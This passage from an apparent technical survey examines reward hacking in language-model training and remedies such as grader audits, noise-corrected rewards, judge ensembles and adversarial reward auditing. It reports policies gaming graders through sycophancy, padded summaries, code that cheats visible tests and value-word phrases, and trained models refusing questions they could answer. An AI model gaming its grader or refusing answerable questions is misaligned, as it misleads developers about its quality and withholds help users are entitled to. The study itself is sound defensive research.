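Before training, the developer can sample replies from the starting policy, ask people whether each one upholds the value, and compare their answers with the grader's scores. Sorting the replies by pattern and by language or dialect gives a false-positive rate for each group. Multiplying that rate by how often the policy writes the pattern gives the pattern's exposure. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, exposure predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first.

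Measuring a grader's errors on rare patterns takes large samples. If a pattern makes up 1% of replies, a sample of 1,000 replies contains about ten instances. If none of the ten upholds care but the grader accepts three, the estimated false-positive rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 60%. Narrowing that interval to five percentage points either side takes about 320 instances, or 32,000 replies, and separate estimates for five dialects take five times as many. If a pattern appears in only one reply in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no instances.

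Lyu and colleagues avoided much of this work by measuring the two rates separately. To measure how often a policy wrote each pattern, they sampled 16 replies to each of 250 problems. A program could search these 4,000 replies, about 5% of the number in one training run, without human labels. To measure false positives, they submitted the most common wording of each pattern as the answer to 471 problems, which gave hundreds of instances of even rare patterns. The exact wording mattered because a judge's acceptance rate for one string could differ from its average for the pattern by up to 67 percentage points. A developer could insert phrases into chatbot replies in the same way, but people would still have to decide which of the altered replies deserved their scores.

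The audit should also cover good replies that the grader rejects. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". One grader rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. After training, the Llama model refused 98% of new questions about former-state capitals that it had known before. In another test with a more lenient grader, changing only those 12 verdicts raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%.

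Twelve answers among 750 training questions barely affect an average error rate, so Yue and Vance recommend counting rejections by kind of question. A developer using a classifier for care might count them separately for questions about money, illness and housing, in each dialect. It is unknown whether the same thing happens in open-ended writing. Yue and Vance tried one task about refusals, but the judges' rejections did not cluster in particular categories.

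An audit can also show where to make repairs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Gupta and Joshi measured false positives task by task before training. They reported that 16 samples per programming task were enough to predict where faulty tests would reward wrong code, and that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the problem. However, an audit of the starting policy cannot measure exploits that emerge only later in training.

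### Correcting rewards for known error rates

A developer who knows the error rates can try to remove their effect by arithmetic. Let *r* be the grader's yes (1) or no (0), *a* the share of bad replies it accepts and *b* the share of good replies it rejects. The corrected reward is

$$\hat r = \frac{r - a}{1 - a - b}$$

If a classifier accepts 10% of bad replies (*a* = 0.1) and rejects 20% of good ones (*b* = 0.2), the corrected reward is 1.29 for an accepted reply and −0.14 for a rejected one. Good replies then receive an average of 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or 1, and bad replies an average of 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14, or 0, so the errors cancel on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) built corrected rewards from a table of error rates in this way, and *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to language models.

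Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so it gives the same advantages with or without the correction formula. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either left out the division or replaced the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without errors.

The error rates were estimated from 20% of the training questions, with half of the correct answers made wrong by changing numbers. This gave 747 right and 747 wrong answers, enough to estimate 1 − *a* − *b*, where *a* and *b* are the two error rates, to within about 18% or 24%, depending on the reward model. Bad graders need many more labels, because halving 1 − *a* − *b* quadruples the number required. With a reward model that accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right ones, the correction raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. Three other combinations of model and grader gained 2.3 to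 4.5 points. On programming, where the grader accepted 53% of wrong answers, the gains were only 1.5 and 0.1 points.

The formula fails when errors depend on the text, because it uses the same *a* and *b* for every reply. It increases every advantage by the same factor, so it can't change which reply earns more. Suppose a grader accepts good replies 70% of the time and strings of value words 98% of the time. With *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0.3, the corrected averages are 1.00 and 1.47, so the value words still earn more. A separate error rate for value words would fix this, but the developer would need a program that recognises them, and that program could withhold the reward without any correction.

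Gupta and Joshi report that a related correction failed when wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, even when it was given the true error rates. Neither that method nor the one by El Mansouri and colleagues has been tested on false positives that a policy can exploit. Estimates of the error rates also become outdated as the policy changes.

### KL penalties and early stopping

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies on three known problems: sycophancy, measured by how often a model gives in when a user disputes a correct answer; padding in summaries; and programs that pass visible tests by cheating. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B.

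| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Summary length (tokens) | Cheating programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO without a remedy | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
| Retrained reward model | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% |
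| Adversarial auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% |

The KL penalty, which limits good and bad changes alike, prevented about 41% of the rise in sycophancy but also 26% of the gain in helpfulness.

Early stopping has the same weakness, and it also requires knowing when to stop. In these experiments, the reward kept rising on all three tasks, but quality peaked early for summaries, collapsed even sooner for programming, and kept rising for a long time for sycophancy. A developer watching only the reward would therefore miss the peak, and no fixed number of steps would suit every task.

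Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that training records, however detailed, can't reveal which replies the grader wrongly accepted. Suppose a grader accepts two kinds of reply, one good and one a trick. The rewards are the same whichever kind is the trick, so every log and gradient is the same too. A rule that suppresses the trick in one case therefore suppresses the good replies in the other. The proof covers KL penalties because they depend only on the policy and the grader. A penalty may still help in practice, as it did in the table, but it can't guarantee fewer tricks without a loss of good replies.

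The missing information has to come from another source, such as people who check some of the accepted replies. Moya and colleagues tested this with a half-billion-parameter model that had to replace digits in a sequence, and a checker that looked only at the last two digits. After ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers revealed whether a random quarter of the accepted answers were correct, and adjusted the updates to make wrong ones less likely, 95.2% were correct. Checking every accepted answer raised this to 97.2%.

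The task had one obvious trick, and the checks were always right. People judging whether replies show care would disagree, and they would have many to judge. A run of 300 steps with 256 replies each produces 76,800 replies, so if the grader accepted half, checking a quarter of those would take 9,600 judgements. Checking much less may not be enough. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments with sums, using a perfect grader at every tenth step meant that runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step.

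### Ensembles of graders

Averaging several graders removes mistakes that only one of them makes. How much this helps depends on the correlation between their errors. For *n* graders with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent graders is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five open models. Ten such judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and adding more like them could never raise that number above 4.8, which is 1 divided by the average correlation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong at once on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

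More accurate judges were not more independent. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of one set of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups made different mistakes. However, the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models, 91.5% against 93.3%.

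These figures describe judges scoring fixed text. In training, a policy can move towards whatever errors the judges share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used the average score given by four language models as the reward for mathematics. Accuracy rose and then fell, while the average score kept rising. Yue and Vance tried a majority vote of five judges on their trivia questions. The vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state capitals, and the trained models refused 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known before training.

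A developer could also lower the reward when graders disagree. But disagreement reveals only the errors that are specific to individual graders, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out. If five care classifiers all overrate the phrase "your poor mother" by the same amount, their scores will match and the reward won't be lowered.

### Retraining the grader

The developer can instead update the grader as the policy changes. People label a sample of the policy's newest replies, the developer trains the grader on them, and the policy resumes training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimization usually decreased from one round to the next, though the gains shrank. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was reliable but limited how far it could improve. Policies that started from other points often failed to recover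 from early over-optimization. So a developer who finds that a policy has been exploiting its grader should probably repair the grader and also return to an earlier policy.

Retraining works well against known tricks. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that researchers retrained on strings it had wrongly accepted. The average number of false positives in a training run fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. But a new search still found strings that the repaired judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block one pattern in four runs, and each time the policy exploited a different pattern. Exposure had correctly predicted the new pattern in three of the four runs.

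A partial repair can help. When Egashira and colleagues made their grader accept the word "python" only 80% of the time instead of always, accuracy eventually recovered partly in one of the runs. At 50%, when answering "python" earned half as much reward on average as a correct sum, the models no longer exploited it. If a value grader's raw score is the reward, an overrated phrase may have to lose more than half of its advantage before ordinary good replies earn more.

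### Looking inside the reward model

Adversarial reward auditing, the method in the last row of the table by Beigi and colleagues, looks for exploitation in the reward model's internal activity. A reward model turns a reply into a long list of numbers and then reduces that list to one score. Two replies with the same score can have very different lists. The method has two stages:

1. The developer freezes the reward model and trains two models against each other. A "hacker" learns to write replies that score highly and escape detection. An "auditor", a small neural network, learns to tell them from genuine replies using the reward model's list of numbers. The genuine examples are replies that people preferred.
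2. The developer freezes the auditor and trains a new policy with the reward

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R(x,y)\,A(h)^{\gamma}$$

*R* is the ordinary reward, *h* is the list of numbers, *A* is the auditor's estimated probability that the reply is genuine, and γ sets how severe the reduction is.

In a test on 500 genuine and 500 exploitative replies, the reward model's scores averaged 0.91 for the genuine replies and 0.89 for the exploitative ones. The auditor's scores averaged 0.89 and 0.21. With γ at 2, these averages would be squared, multiplying the rewards by about 0.79 and 0.04. A policy could then get little reward from exploitative replies, even though the auditor misclassified 4% to 9% of replies.

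The auditor and the retrained reward model in the table learned from the same hacker's replies, so the lower sycophancy with the auditor (36.4%, against 43.1% with the retrained model) shows that the auditor added something beyond the data. The auditor was also the only remedy in the table that kept nearly all the gain in helpfulness. But auditors did not always work on new kinds of exploitation. An auditor trained on sycophancy could detect padding, and vice versa, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, but transfer to or from cheating in programs was much weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62.

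The method requires access to the reward model's internals, which is possible with an encoder such as Mformer but usually not with a commercial model behind an interface. It also depends on accurate labels. Beigi and colleagues checked their genuine examples against separate measures of each task, but no such measure exists for care. If annotators mistook sympathetic phrases for care, the auditor's genuine examples would include those phrases, and the auditor would fail to flag them.

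### Held-out graders

After training, the developer can score the policy with a second grader that wasn't used to train it. If the first grader's scores rise much more than the second's, the policy has probably learned to give responses that the first grader wrongly scores highly. This check works only if the two graders make different mistakes, and graders trained on the same labels often make the same ones.

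Suppose annotators marked "your poor mother" as care no matter what followed it. The phrase then predicts the label, so any competent encoder trained on those labels will learn that association, whatever its design. When the policy starts using the phrase, both graders' scores rise. A test on unused texts from the same corpus wouldn't reveal the problem, because the test labels contain the same mistake. If shared label errors account for half of the variance in each grader's errors, and the rest is independent, the correlation between the two graders' errors is 0.5. By the formula for ensembles, the two are equivalent to 1.33 independent graders.

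Adding a second judge that differs only in its training seed, which sets the random choices made during training, helps very little. Hossain and colleagues trained pairs of judges this way. The errors within these pairs had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while those of different models had an average correlation of 0.24. Adding the second seed raised the effective number of judges by only 0.11. A different model is a better choice, and it should also be trained on labels that different people made under different instructions.

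Even a strong held-out grader can reward the same tricks as the grader used in training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that used reasoning models as training judges and a separate "gold" judge to measure the results. The policies learned to write answers that the gold judge also overrated, and reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative writing test.

### Human ratings and behavioural tests

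People can rate replies the model gave to the same prompts before and after training, in random order and without knowing which is which. Small changes take many ratings to detect. In the study by Poole and Jahanbakhsh, steering raised readers' ratings of the target values by 0.19 on average. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, detecting a difference of 0.2 with 80% power takes about 565 independent ratings of each version. Raters should judge separately whether a reply expresses care and whether its advice would help, since training could improve one and worsen the other.

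Human ratings can also validate an automatic check, but the check may be less accurate on some kinds of answers than the average agreement suggests. Yue and Vance used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to check answers and asked people to label 200 of them. People agreed with Claude on 93% of the items they could settle. The study's main finding depended most on answers that a trained policy had refused and Claude had marked correct, and people confirmed 85% of those.

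Behavioural tests measure what a policy does rather than whether its text expresses a value. Yue and Vance sorted refusals by kind of question and found a loss of answers about capitals that overall accuracy and refusal rates had not revealed. When they blocked the words "I don't know", the Llama model gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused to name. Training had changed its willingness to answer much more than its knowledge.

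A developer of a caring chatbot could count how many replies give a tired carer a usable phone number, before and after training. Other test prompts could use African-American English or ask whether to stop a parent's medicine. A program or a nurse can check many of these replies without a value classifier, but the tests cover only failures that somebody thought of. Gupta and Joshi also recommend measuring the grader's false positives and false negatives on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, which would show how outdated the original audit had become.

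### One average or several judgements

Annotators disagree about values, but a reward has to combine their judgements into one number before the policy can learn from it. The developer can average the labels before training the classifier, but the classifier then never learns who disagreed. To keep that information, the developer can instead train the classifier to predict each annotator's or group's judgement and combine the predictions afterwards. Wang and colleagues describe similar systems that predict separate scores for aspects of quality and combine them with learned weights. They argue that reducing many criteria to a single score makes the reward easier for a policy to exploit.

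The table shows the earlier example of two replies about family loyalty, for which a model predicted three annotators' judgements. The predicted probabilities are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10 for the first reply, and 0.60 for all three annotators for the second. For the second rule, the first two annotators form one group and the third forms another.

| Rule | First reply | Second reply | Who decides the weights |
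|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all annotators | 0.65 | 0.60 | Whoever recruited the annotators |
| Average of the two groups | 0.51 | 0.60 | Whoever defined the groups |
| Average minus half the standard deviation | 0.46 | 0.60 | Whoever set the penalty for disagreement |
| Lowest probability | 0.10 | 0.60 | The developer, who gives each annotator a veto |

The simple average is not neutral, because its weights depend on who was available to label. In the Twitter corpus, a few people labelled most of the tweets, so a classifier trained on the pooled labels mostly learns their views. The other rules require somebody to state the weights, and small choices can change the result. In this example, subtracting 0.13 standard deviations is enough to make the second reply win. If a system learns its weights from overall preferences, the people who gave those preferences set the weights, probably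 without knowing it. A developer could also let each user choose whose judgement to apply, using a classifier calibrated to groups with shared values.

No published experiment appears to have compared a policy trained on an averaged value reward with one trained on a reward that keeps disagreement. Williams found that the formula for combining scores made little difference, but those scores were for different principles rather than from people who disagreed about the same one.

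Preserving annotators' disagreement also may not make a reward harder to exploit. In the model by Ren and colleagues, the predictions for all 23 annotators depend on one BERT encoder, so an error in how it encodes a phrase could raise them all together.
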